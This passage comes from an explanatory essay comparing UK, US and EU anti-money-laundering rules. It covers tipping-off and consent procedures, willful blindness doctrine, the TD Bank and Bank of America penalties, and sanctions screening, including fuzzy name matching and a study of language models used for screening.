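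In 2010 the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a customer must at some point become entitled to know more, but the trial judge later held that HSBC had no duty to tell Shah. Walters testified that a covert police investigation began shortly after the first report and extended to third parties and the source of the money, so disclosure could have done harm even if Shah was innocent. The judge also doubted that the information would have satisfied the Reserve Bank. There is some evidence the other way. In June 2007 SOCA wrote that it was not investigating Shah and never had been, and the Reserve Bank released his money within about ten days. The judge called the letter misleading because the Metropolitan Police had been investigating Shah.

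Silence also doesn't fully hide a bank's suspicion when the customer can see that a payment has been stopped. By the end of October 2006, Shah had worked out that HSBC was probably acting under the Proceeds of Crime Act. UKFIU tells businesses that they may continue to review the file and write letters during the notice period, provided they keep the risk of tipping off in mind. Prosecutions for tipping off are uncommon. In *POCA Advisory Issue 3*, Clare and Clifford (2026) describe *R v Osmond*, on which the Court of Appeal ruled this year, as a rare example.

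The American rule is simpler and in one respect stricter, because a bank must keep its report secret even if disclosing it would not harm any investigation. The bank may still discuss the underlying facts, and the joint statement of September 2026 gives examples. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that a restriction, delay or account closure may relate to suspected fraud. The statement did not change the law, but it should reassure banks that had treated the whole subject as forbidden. An American bank in HSBC's position could have asked Shah to document why the money was going back to Geneva. If the account manager's answer had reached Wigley, or if Wigley had asked Shah directly, one of Wigley's main reasons for suspicion might have disappeared.

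### How often the British system stops money

In the year to March 2025, businesses made 57,666 consent requests, according to UKFIU's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. That was about one in 15 of the 866,616 suspicion reports UKFIU received. Decisions took 2.8 days on average, down from 3.11 days a year earlier, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The requests led to 2,048 court orders and other measures freezing or confiscating money, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The authorities thereby denied suspected criminals £382.6 million, a record and 59% more than the year before. The total varies widely from year to year. It fell from £272.6 million in 2022-23 to £240.1 million in 2023-24, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*. The total also includes money that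 is only frozen, some of which may go back to its owners.

There was about one such measure for every 28 requests, so most requests ended without one and the customer usually faced a delay. That doesn't prove those customers were innocent, since the police may consent and keep watching.

Clifford Chance's *NCA annual report highlights* (2025) reports that refusals rose in 2023-24 and that police made wider use of moratorium extensions. UKFIU's *SARs Annual Report 2024* adds that refusals in cases with no earlier police investigation rose by 61%. That rise is good evidence for the procedure, because in those cases the bank's request seems to have alerted the authorities to something new while they could still stop the payment.

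The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed the system in 2019. It found that banks sent too many poor-quality reports, partly because staff were unsure what counted as suspicion. It also criticised the freezing of whole accounts over a small suspect sum, which could leave a family or business unable to pay its bills. It recommended keeping the consent procedure, but adding official guidance on suspicion, a standard form for reports and a way to set aside only the suspect amount.

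Parliament adopted the last idea in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A bank can now let a customer use the rest of an account if it keeps back at least the value of the suspect money. The Act also lets businesses return less than £1,000, without asking for consent, to a customer they are dropping. The first change might have helped Shah with Kabra's payment. Wigley had treated the whole account as tainted, but Shah's barrister argued that the payment was to come from a separate deposit of about $1 million that nobody suspected.

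Guidance has improved too. Regulation Tomorrow's *UKFIU publishes best practice guidance regarding SARs regime* (2025) describes a guide with good and poor examples of consent requests. Requests have fallen from a peak of about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, and UKFIU attributes part of the fall to the higher money limit, according to The Paypers.

### Reporting and carrying on in the United States

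American law has no general consent procedure and has less need of one, because the main federal laundering offences require knowledge that the money comes from crime. Willful blindness counts as knowledge, but mere suspicion does not, so a banker who only suspects a customer can make the payment without committing these offences. The bank files its report within 30 days and normally carries on. Filing does not protect a banker who knows the money comes from crime.

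In 1992, Congress gave banks broad immunity for reporting. A customer cannot successfully sue a bank for sending a report or not telling him about it, although courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The immunity does not cover a refusal to pay, so an American bank that blocks a payment on suspicion needs some other justification, such as a clause in the account agreement. Britain added a similar immunity in 2015 for people who make consent requests in good faith.

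American banks can also keep a customer they have reported, but an opinion article, American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, argues that this freedom is shrinking in practice. For 25 years, banks could keep a customer while repeatedly reporting him, and use the reports to show that they were vigilant. Now that FinCEN has said it does not want repetition for its own sake, the article argues, examiners will expect a bank that has recognised a risk to reduce it, perhaps by asking for documents, restricting certain transactions or ending the relationship. The article predicts that ordinary retail customers will suffer first, because they bring in little revenue and suspicious transfers often make up most of a suspect account's activity.

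The incentive is real, but the argument overstates the guidance. The October 2025 answers removed an expected review and reduced paperwork, and the article accepts that the Bank Secrecy Act imposes no duty to close accounts. It gives no figures showing that closures have risen. A cautious bank could still reach the article's conclusion, because having filed many reports on a customer would look bad if that customer turned out to be a criminal.

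### The European Union's short hold

The European Union has chosen a shorter pause. Under Article 71 of Regulation 2024/1624, a bank must not carry out a transaction that it knows or suspects to be linked to crime until it has reported the transaction and followed any instructions from the FIU. If the FIU has not told it to stop within three working days, the bank may go ahead after assessing the risk. The regulation became law in 2024, but most of it, including this article, applies only from 10 July 2027. Existing EU law requires banks to report before they pay but sets no common three-day limit.

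The article makes an exception where holding the payment is impossible or would probably frustrate efforts to catch the people behind it. In those cases, the bank pays first and reports immediately afterwards. Walters had the same worry about Shah's $28 million, and testified that a delay would alert people and draw attention to everyone involved.

### Comparing the three designs

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union from July 2027 |
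|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to seven working days, then 31 days or more after a refusal | Normally none | Three working days unless the FIU intervenes |
| Harm to innocent customers | Missed payments, often without an explanation | Little from the report itself | Similar to the UK, but usually shorter |
| Value to investigators | A chance to freeze money before it moves | A record of money that has often gone, from a customer who may suspect nothing | A brief chance to freeze money, with an exception to avoid alerting suspects |
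| Who decides on the payment | The state, or the bank if the state does not refuse in time | The bank | The FIU if it intervenes, otherwise the bank |

Suppose the baker with the unexplained $80,000 asks her bank to send it on to a third country. If she is helping a fraudster, the American system may give investigators a good record of where the money went, but the victim will have lost it. The British system gives investigators a few days to stop the payment. If the money is really a legacy from her aunt and she owes it to a builder, the American system doesn't delay her payment, while the British one may make her miss a deadline.

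A pause is therefore most useful when a payment would be hard to reverse and someone who knows more than the bank can answer quickly. UKFIU can compare a request with other banks' reports and police files. A pause that only gave Wigley more time with his own papers would have achieved little, though he could have learned more by calling Shah's account manager.

The British bank also leaves part of an awkward decision to an official. The bank must form the suspicion, but the official can then refuse consent or let the payment through. An American bank that keeps a suspect customer has to defend that choice alone, perhaps years later, which gives it a reason to drop him even though the law lets it carry on.

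## TD Bank and Bank of America: the duty to ask questions

The main American laundering offences require knowledge, so a banker who suspects a customer has a reason not to find out more. If he asks where the money came from and learns that it came from crime, he can no longer lawfully move it, and the bank may lose a profitable customer.

American law removes much of the benefit of staying ignorant. Courts treat willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth, as knowledge. The Bank Secrecy Act also requires every bank to run an adequate programme for detecting suspicious activity. Regulators can punish a bank that lacks one without showing that anyone there had a guilty mind about any particular customer.

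### The estate agent and the drug dealer

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in a patent case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by its French competitor SEB, copied it and supplied the copies to American sellers. It hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design, and he found none. SEB could win only if Pentalpha had known that the sales would infringe a patent. The Court held that willful blindness would do instead of knowledge, and that it has two parts:

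1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact is true.
2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Pentalpha met both requirements. It copied SEB's fryer because it thought the design was valuable. Its chief executive, who held American patents, knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. The Court could see no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

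The Court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, in which a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which he should have known but did not. Neither recklessness nor negligence amounts to knowledge. A bank must report at a much lower threshold, "reason to suspect", so a banker can have far more than enough reason to file a report without being willfully blind.

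*United States v. Campbell* (1992), an earlier decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, concerned Ellen Campbell, an estate agent in North Carolina doing ordinary work for a client. The client, Mark Lawing, was a drug dealer who said he ran a car-customising business. He came to viewings in a Porsche during working hours, and once showed her a briefcase holding $20,000 in cash to prove that he could afford a house.

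Lawing agreed to pay $182,500 for a lakeside property and then failed to get a loan. He proposed to pay $60,000 of the price in cash, off the books, and to sign a new contract for $122,500. Campbell passed the offer to the sellers, who accepted. The buyer's side delivered the cash in a paper grocery bag, and the closing documents showed the false price.

A jury convicted Campbell of money laundering, but the trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of evidence that she knew enough. The appeals court disagreed on two points. First, it was enough if Campbell knew that Lawing wanted to hide drug money. Prosecutors did not have to prove that she wanted to hide it too, since her own aim was presumably a commission. Second, they could prove her knowledge by showing that she had deliberately avoided learning what would otherwise have been obvious, though not by showing mere carelessness or an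 honest mistake.

The evidence that she had done so was mixed. The Porsche and the cash were consistent with a successful garage owner. The false contract was much more damaging, because it showed that Lawing was hiding something and that she was helping, though a buyer might also understate a price to cheat on tax. The most damaging evidence was one witness's testimony that Campbell had said before the sale that the money "may have been drug money". The court ruled that a jury could infer willful blindness from this evidence, but it also upheld the trial judge's alternative order, which gave Campbell a new trial rather than an acquittal.

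It is less clear whether she would meet the second part of the *Global-Tech* test. Pentalpha took a step to stay ignorant when it withheld a fact from its lawyer, while Campbell, as far as the evidence showed, only failed to ask. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), the Seventh Circuit overturned the drug conviction of a man who had helped to smuggle cash to Mexico and said he thought the money came from smuggling migrants. He had shown little curiosity, but prosecutors had no evidence that he had acted to avoid the truth. On that reading, willful blindness covers people who are already nearly sure and take steps to avoid becoming certain, and it does not create a general duty to ask questions.

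### When nobody is looking

The doctrine is easier to apply to one estate agent with one client than to a bank, where a teller sees the cash, a branch manager knows the customer and an analyst in another state sees the transfers. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The bank filed no currency reports. The First Circuit allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, so that a company could not escape liability by dividing information among departments. Other courts have been reluctant to infer a guilty intention by combining what several innocent employees knew.

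If a bank has switched off its monitoring, its employees may honestly know nothing, and even a generous rule for adding up their knowledge cannot supply facts that nobody collected. The programme requirement covers this case because the bank is at fault for the missing controls, whatever its employees believed about a customer. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which settled the agency's case against Bank of America, adds ongoing customer due diligence to the four older pillars of a compliance programme.

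FinCEN can impose these civil penalties only for "willful" violations, but according to a footnote in the order, reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough. The government does not have to show that the bank knew it was breaking the law or had a bad motive. *Global-Tech* treats recklessness as less culpable than willful blindness, so a bank can "willfully" violate the Bank Secrecy Act through recklessness that would not be enough to convict its employees of money laundering.

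### TD Bank: "easy target"

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate compliance programme, to file inaccurate currency reports and to launder money. The Justice Department said TD Bank was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money.

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. It left out most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most wages and bill payments. The bank did this largely to save money. Executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to rise from year to year even as the bank grew and its risks increased.

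Da Ying Sze, known to staff as David, ran the largest laundering network that exploited these gaps. He moved more than $470 million through TD Bank between January 2018 and February 2021. He and his associates brought large amounts of cash to branches, deposited it in accounts held in other people's names, and withdrew it as official bank checks and wire transfers. They gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 they moved.

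Sze made little effort to hide. Many of his deposits were far above $10,000, so the bank had to file currency reports, which are supposed to name the person who brings in the cash. Employees often left his name off, so those reports reached the government without their most useful information.

Two other schemes exploited different weaknesses. In one, a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell company accounts between 2021 and 2023 before the bank reported it. In the other, a network deposited drug money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees helped the network move about $39 million by opening accounts and issuing dozens of cards.

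The bank failed even though its staff were suspicious. In August 2020, one branch manager wrote to another about Sze's activity, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". Later that year, a manager warned his regional superiors that his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. In February 2021, a branch employee saw that the network had bought more than $1 million of bank checks with cash in a single day, and asked how this was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". In another exchange, a compliance employee asked what criminals thought of the bank, and a manager answered that it was an "easy target".

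Anyone who wrote that a transaction was "100%" laundering was claiming much more than a high probability. In Sze's case, the bank needed someone with the authority and incentive to act on what its tellers were saying, not further inquiry. The Colombian scheme and the unmonitored transfers were different, because the bank was unlikely to notice them unless it built a system to detect them. A duty to ask questions would therefore have addressed only part of what went wrong.

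TD's penalties came to roughly $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026). About $1.9 billion of that went to the Justice Department in fines and forfeiture. FinCEN assessed $1.3 billion, its largest penalty ever against a bank, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities*. The agencies credited some of the payments against each other. TD also had to accept outside monitors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, barred TD's two American banks from growing beyond about $434 billion in total assets. That restriction may have hurt more than the fines, because TD could not end it with a single payment.

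### Bank of America: late reports on $5 billion

Two years later, regulators penalised Bank of America, a much larger bank whose conduct was less outrageous, according to the published findings. On 13 October 2026, FinCEN assessed a $1.2 billion penalty against the bank, the second-largest in the United States, for conduct between January 2018 and July 2025. The OCC assessed $750 million, a record for that agency. FinCEN counted the OCC's penalty toward its own, so the bank owed $1.2 billion in total for the anti-money-laundering violations. A separate sanctions settlement added $11.6 million.

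Bank of America failed to report more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions on time, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). Over $1 billion of this involved what the Treasury considers priority risks, including Chinese money laundering networks, fraud, and trade deals linked to the US-Mexico border that may have disguised criminal payments. The bank admitted that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act by failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, carry out due diligence on accounts it held for foreign banks, and file suspicious activity reports. It did not plead guilty to a crime. It admitted willfulness only in the civil sense, which includes recklessness, so the admission does not mean that its managers knew they were helping launderers.

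The OCC found that Bank of America knew for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to its investigators, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The bank's monitoring system did not properly cover trillions of dollars of transactions. Key staff lacked training in identifying and investigating suspicious activity, and internal auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found.

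Brown (2026), in *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*, reports officials' findings that the bank put revenue first, limited its compliance resources and at times relied on law enforcement and other outsiders to spot suspicious activity. Banks are supposed to give investigators new leads, and a bank that waits for a police inquiry can add detail to an existing case but will seldom start one.

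In its reply, Bank of America said it had spent billions of dollars on technology, had thousands of employees fighting financial crime, and was far along in fixing the problems. An earlier case shows how a large system can still leave questions unasked. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, over missed reports of suspicious activity. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, Merrill relied mainly on its parent's software, which grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. Scoring is a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but whoever sets the scores also decides which customers nobody will look at, so the bank has to keep testing what it ignores. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* draws a similar lesson about using monitoring technology without proper oversight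 or in-house investigators who have the power to act.

Regulators had warned the bank before they fined it. The OCC (2024) issued a cease-and-desist order in December 2024, citing late reports of suspicious activity and a previously identified weakness in customer due diligence that the bank had not corrected. More than a year later, the bank was still not escalating suspicious activity properly. The UBS brokerage that FinCEN fined in August 2026 had a similar history. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, writes that the broker failed to fix monitoring gaps identified in a 2018 settlement, and that more than 50,000 foreign currency wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored as a result.

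These cases come close to institutional willful blindness. Each bank could know that it wasn't monitoring payments it should have monitored, even if it knew nothing about a particular launderer. Blaming a bank for that gap is fairer than blaming it for failing to suspect a particular customer, because the fault does not depend on hindsight. An examiner can establish that a bank left a class of payments unmonitored without knowing whether any of them were criminal.

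### What makes a bank ask, and when it may stop

A bank asks its first questions when a customer opens an account. If the customer is a company, the 2016 rule on company ownership requires the bank to identify each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. The bank can generally rely on what the company says about its owners, unless it knows something that reasonably casts doubt on the answer. The rule also limits how far the bank must ask, since it does not normally have to identify someone who owns 10%.

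Later questions depend on events, most basically activity that doesn't fit the customer's profile, such as the $80,000 wire to the baker. News can also be a trigger. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that UBS failed to act on negative press about high-risk customers with ties to Russia and Latin America, which contributed to hundreds of late reports. A third party with no obvious connection to the customer may also be a trigger. Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* describes the Treasury's finding that Bank of America responded slowly to concerns about customers who received payments from unknown third parties, some possibly linked to drug money.

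Accounts for foreign banks require more checks, because the American bank cannot see the people whose payments pass through them. FinCEN's order lists what the American bank must consider, including the foreign bank's business, markets and record on money laundering, the quality of supervision in its home country, the expected account activity and the length of the relationship. The American bank must then review the account periodically to see whether the activity matches what it learned.

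The reporting rule is the best guide to when a bank may stop asking questions. A bank that has a reasonable explanation for a payment need not report it merely for being out of character. The bank doesn't have to discover every fact or prove the explanation true.

Before accepting the lawyer's letter about the baker's inheritance from her aunt, the analyst might check that the law firm exists, that the wire came from its account, and that the amount matches the letter. If all three check out, she has a reasonable explanation and can close the file without separately confirming the aunt's death. But if the wire came from a trading company in a third country, the letter doesn't explain the payment, and she can't close the file just because she has the letter.

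If the baker refuses to explain, the analyst doesn't have to keep asking until she solves the case. She can report what she knows and leave the rest to investigators. Under FATF's standards, a bank that cannot complete its checks on a customer should decline or end the relationship and consider filing a report. The standards also allow a bank to stop its checks and file a report if it believes that more questions would tip the customer off.

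Unlike an analyst who stops asking questions once an answer satisfies her, Campbell, on the prosecution's account, stopped while she still thought the money might come from drugs, and went on with the sale. Her remark would have been a good reason to ask Lawing for his business's tax returns or bank statements. If they had shown enough income for a $182,500 house, the remark would have looked like a worry she had taken seriously and resolved.

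### The November 2026 proposal

In an order of 13 February 2026, FinCEN lifted the requirement that banks repeat ownership checks on existing company customers, according to Burlingham's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief Order on Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. FinCEN's November proposal would write that relief into the rule. It would also specify what banks must obtain about each owner and confirm that they may collect more where this could help them manage risk or answer regulators' concerns, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

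Dropping the repeated check makes sense. The baker opening a savings account alongside her current account is almost no evidence of whether the bakery has changed hands, so asking again mostly collects the same information. A bank learns more by asking when it sees a new signatory or a sudden change in the payments. The FDIC (2026) supports the proposal, and its chairman, Travis Hill, expects more flexibility to let banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

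The power to collect more information is harder to assess. Without a fixed list, a bank doesn't know when it has asked enough, and an examiner who reviews a bad case may want to know why the bank didn't ask more. Banks' own questions have also become more important, because the administration has eliminated most of the separate reporting of company ownership to the US government, as Sanneh (2026) points out in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. A bank's file may now be one of the few places where investigators can find an owner's name.

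### A duty without an end

Critics of the duty to inquire argue that it has no natural stopping point. The baker's letter explains the $80,000, but not where her aunt got the money. If the aunt had sold a flat, the bank could ask who bought it, and then how the buyer paid. The law limits the duty by requiring only a "reasonable explanation", but an analyst deciding whether to close a file has to guess how someone else will read that phrase years later.

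Her safest response is to produce documents, because an examiner can check a file for a form, a search result and a supervisor's signature more easily than he can judge how carefully an analyst thought. The duty may therefore reward the appearance of inquiry. TD's currency reports on Sze support this complaint somewhat, since the bank filed forms about his cash but left out his name. Bank of America also spent billions of dollars and still did not file timely reports.

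FinCEN has accepted part of the criticism. Its April 2026 proposal on compliance programmes separates faults in a programme's design from faults in its daily operation, a distinction meant to stop regulators from confusing the two (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A missing signature would then be weaker evidence that the whole programme was defective. The proposal also shifts attention towards higher-risk customers, which could let an analyst close the baker's file sooner and spend longer on a foreign bank's account. Greenberg Traurig notes that banks would still have to carry out ongoing due diligence.

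Abolishing the duty would create a worse problem, because banks could profit from not knowing about laundering. Suppose monitoring costs a bank $100 million a year and would expose launderers who bring in $20 million in fees. If the bank were liable only for what its staff knew, it could save the $100 million, keep the $20 million and be safer from prosecution. Competitors that monitored honestly would have higher costs and fewer customers. The doctrine of willful blindness would not stop this, because nobody at a bank that never looked would believe that any particular customer was a launderer.

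TD's flat budget shows that the temptation is real, but the penalties may not be large enough to remove it. Bank of America's $1.2 billion penalty comes to $160 million a year over the seven and a half years of violations, for a bank with about $2.7 trillion in assets. No public figure shows how much the bank saved by spending too little on compliance, so outsiders can't tell whether it saved more than the penalty. Banks would find it harder to treat a cap on growth, such as TD's, as a cost of doing business.

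The reply justifies requiring banks to look, but not every question they ask. The strongest findings against TD and Bank of America concerned whole classes of payments that the banks did not monitor and suspicions that they did not pass on, and asking the baker for a fourth document would not have fixed either problem.

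## Sanctions screening: liability without knowledge

On 24 February 2015, the US Treasury put SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company, on its main sanctions list as a drug trafficker. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple checked its developers against the updated list the same day, but its software found no match because the company was listed as "SIS DOO" in Apple's records and "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list (the suffix is roughly the Slovenian for "Ltd"). Apple kept selling the apps and paying SIS for them for more than two years.

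The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most American sanctions, describes the resulting settlement in *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). Apple paid $466,912. OFAC did not have to show that anyone at Apple knew about the listing, because civil liability for dealing with a listed party is strict. A bank can therefore break sanctions law even if it asks every sensible question about a customer.

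Apple had other chances to notice that SIS was on the sanctions list. The address it held for SIS matched the one on the list. The company's majority owner, whom the Treasury had listed on the same day, was in Apple's records as an account administrator, but Apple screened only people recorded as developers. Within two months, Apple let SIS transfer some of its apps to a second company, formed days after the listing. Apple identified SIS as a listed company in February 2017, after improving its screening software, and immediately stopped paying that account, but it kept paying the second company for months.

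The newsletter Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020) compares Apple's screening failure with that of Cobham Holdings, which OFAC penalised in 2018 over sales to a buyer for which Cobham's screening had found no match. A listed company owned 51 per cent of the buyer, which made the buyer off limits even though it was not itself on the list.

### How a bank screens a payment

The United States, the UK, the European Union and the United Nations each publish sanctions lists. A bank checks its customers against the relevant lists when they open accounts and again when the lists change. It also checks the parties to a payment before sending it. If the screening software finds a possible match, an analyst compares details such as date of birth, address and passport number with those on the list.

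A listed person could evade sanctions by trading through a company, so OFAC also blocks any company in which listed persons together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. Suppose three listed men each own 20 per cent of a shipping firm. The firm is blocked, but the American ownership rule requires a bank to identify an owner only if he holds at least 25 per cent, so the bank could follow that rule exactly and never learn the men's names. British sanctions cover companies that a listed person majority-owns or otherwise controls, and control can be harder to establish than a shareholding.

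An American bank that finds a forbidden payment must either block or reject it. If a listed party has an interest in the money, the bank blocks the payment by moving the money into a frozen, interest-bearing account, and cannot send it back. If the payment breaks the rules but no listed party has an interest in it, as with some trade with an embargoed country, the bank rejects it and the sender keeps the money. The bank must report either step to OFAC within ten business days. A mistaken block does more harm than a mistaken rejection, because an innocent customer loses the use of the money until someone corrects the error.

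### Looser matching and innocent names

Most screening programs use fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are instead of requiring them to be identical. A common method counts the characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Replacing one of the 17 characters in "NPC International" produces "NVC International", so the two names score 94 out of 100.

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested such methods at the Federal Reserve Board. They took names from OFAC's lists and made up variants of each, some that a bank should recognise and some that belong to somebody else. Simple character counting gives these scores for three of their examples:

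| Name on the list | Same organisation, written differently | Different organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd: 78 | Haven Banking Co.: 50 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellat Ins. Co.: 54 | Mellot Insurance Corp.: 79 |
| NPC International | N.P.C. Int'l: 29 | NVC International: 94 |

A bank that reviews only scores of 90 or more would miss all three listed organisations and flag one innocent one. Lowering the limit to 75 would catch one listed organisation and flag two innocent ones, and lowering it to 50 would catch two listed organisations and flag all three innocent ones. A real bank compares each listed name with a vast number of customers and payments, nearly all of them innocent, so lowering the limit adds many more false alerts than true ones.

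Software can do better by first removing punctuation and spelling out abbreviations. That would raise every name in the middle column to 100, and it would have caught SIS. This method works less well for names that come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, which, according to Allen and Hatfield, are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists.

In February 2023, a person on the UK's Russia sanctions list opened a Bank of Scotland account with a British passport that spelled the name differently. The bank's sanctions software raised no alert, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) by the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), OFAC's British counterpart. A separate check for politicians and their associates matched the spelling, but the employee who reviewed the match wrongly concluded that the UK had taken the customer off its list. The bank processed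 24 payments worth £77,383 before it restricted the account, and OFSI fined it £160,000.

There are no good public figures for the share of screening alerts that are false. Verifex, in *How we built a sanctions screening API*, puts it at 90 to 95 per cent but does not explain how it got the number. Sayari (2026) reports that analysts at a large American bank spent up to 95 per cent of their time clearing false positives. Both companies sell screening products, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

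In Allen and Hatfield's test, large language models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy-matching method and found 11 per cent more true matches. The models took almost half a second per comparison, more than ten thousand times as long as the older methods, but using them only for uncertain cases cut the total time by 45 per cent without losing accuracy. The test compared pairs of names and addresses, many of them deliberately difficult, so it doesn't predict how many alerts a working bank would avoid. It also left out the names of individuals.

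OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that false positives become cheap if no human has to read them, which is probably true of the bank's labour costs. But the bank is just as liable when a program wrongly clears a listed customer as when an analyst does, and an innocent customer still loses access to his money when the program wrongly confirms a match.

### What the state must prove

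Criminal sanctions cases require much more proof than civil ones. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions programmes, a criminal conviction carries up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An employee who paid SIS because the software had found no match would not be guilty.

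The main US money-laundering offences also require knowledge, but sanctions law doesn't even require the money to come from crime. Apple's customers may have paid for SIS's apps with their wages, but the payments were unlawful because of who received them.

Although knowledge is irrelevant to whether a company has broken the civil rules, it matters greatly to the penalty. OFAC's enforcement guidelines first ask whether the case is egregious. That depends mainly on whether the company acted willfully or recklessly and whether its managers were aware of the conduct, along with the harm done and the company's size and experience. The answer, together with whether the company reported itself, sets the starting point:

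| | Company disclosed the violation voluntarily | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the transactions, up to a cap | An amount from a fixed schedule |
| Egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

OFAC then adjusts the figure for factors such as the quality of the company's controls, its cooperation and its efforts to fix the problems. Apple's customers had paid $1,152,868 for the blocked apps. Because Apple disclosed the violations and OFAC judged them not egregious, the base penalty was half of that, $576,434, which OFAC then reduced by 19 per cent. If OFAC had judged them egregious, the base penalty could have been as high as $37 million. OFAC accused Apple of "reckless disregard" for sanctions, so even a finding of recklessness does not always make a case egregious.

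Companies that had clear warning face much heavier penalties. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), Gracetown, a New York property manager, processed 24 payments totalling $31,250 for a company ultimately owned by the sanctioned Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. OFAC had warned Gracetown against such dealings, and the company failed to report blocked assets for almost four years. Its penalty was $7.1 million, over 200 times the value of the payments, while Apple's was about 40 per cent of the value of its payments. Aiotec, a German company that conspired to get an Australian plastics plant to Iran through an American seller, agreed to pay $14.55 million for a single violation, according to OFAC (2024).

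The size of a settlement depends on more than the number of violations. Under OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), TradeStation, a broker that had served people in Iran, Syria and Crimea, paid $1.1 million for 481 violations that it had disclosed and that OFAC judged not egregious. A month earlier, an individual who had helped run four Syrian property companies paid $3.8 million for 20 violations that the individual had not disclosed and that OFAC (2026) judged egregious.

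A company can pay a large sum without any finding that it acted deliberately. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) describes a $1.72 million settlement by IMG Academy, a Florida school and sports academy, over tuition and other payments involving two sanctioned individuals. OFAC judged the case not egregious, but the school hadn't reported itself, and the aggravating and mitigating factors offset each other.

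### The UK drops the knowledge test

Until 2022, OFSI could fine a company only if the company knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching sanctions. The law firm Brodies explains that Parliament removed that requirement for fines in the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022 but kept it for criminal prosecutions. The change took effect on 15 June 2022, during the rush of sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The maximum fine is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is higher.

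Another Apple case shows the difference. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) on Apple Distribution International, an Irish subsidiary, concerns two App Store payments to Okko, a Russian streaming service. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had sold Okko to JSC New Opportunities in May 2022. The UK sanctioned New Opportunities at 11 a.m. on 29 June. The subsidiary had already ordered a payment of about £356,000 to Okko, and the money went out around the time the sanctions took effect. On 30 June it ordered a second payment, of about £279,000, which reached Okko four weeks later.

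OFSI found that the subsidiary had no intent, no knowledge and no cause to suspect a breach, and still fined it £390,000. Under the old test, that finding would have ruled out a fine. Two similar payments from April 2022, worth £1.16 million, came before the change in the law, so OFSI did not treat them as breaches, but it did consider them when judging how serious the case was.

The subsidiary's level of care still affected the outcome. OFSI criticised it for relying on developers' own declarations and on outside data suppliers, who had missed press reports of Okko's sale, when it could have asked Russian developers directly who owned them. But OFSI accepted that there had been very little time to cancel the first payment, and said it had included that payment only because another followed a month later. It cut a starting figure of £600,000 by 35 per cent to reflect voluntary disclosure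 and settlement.

### Bank of America's dismissed alerts

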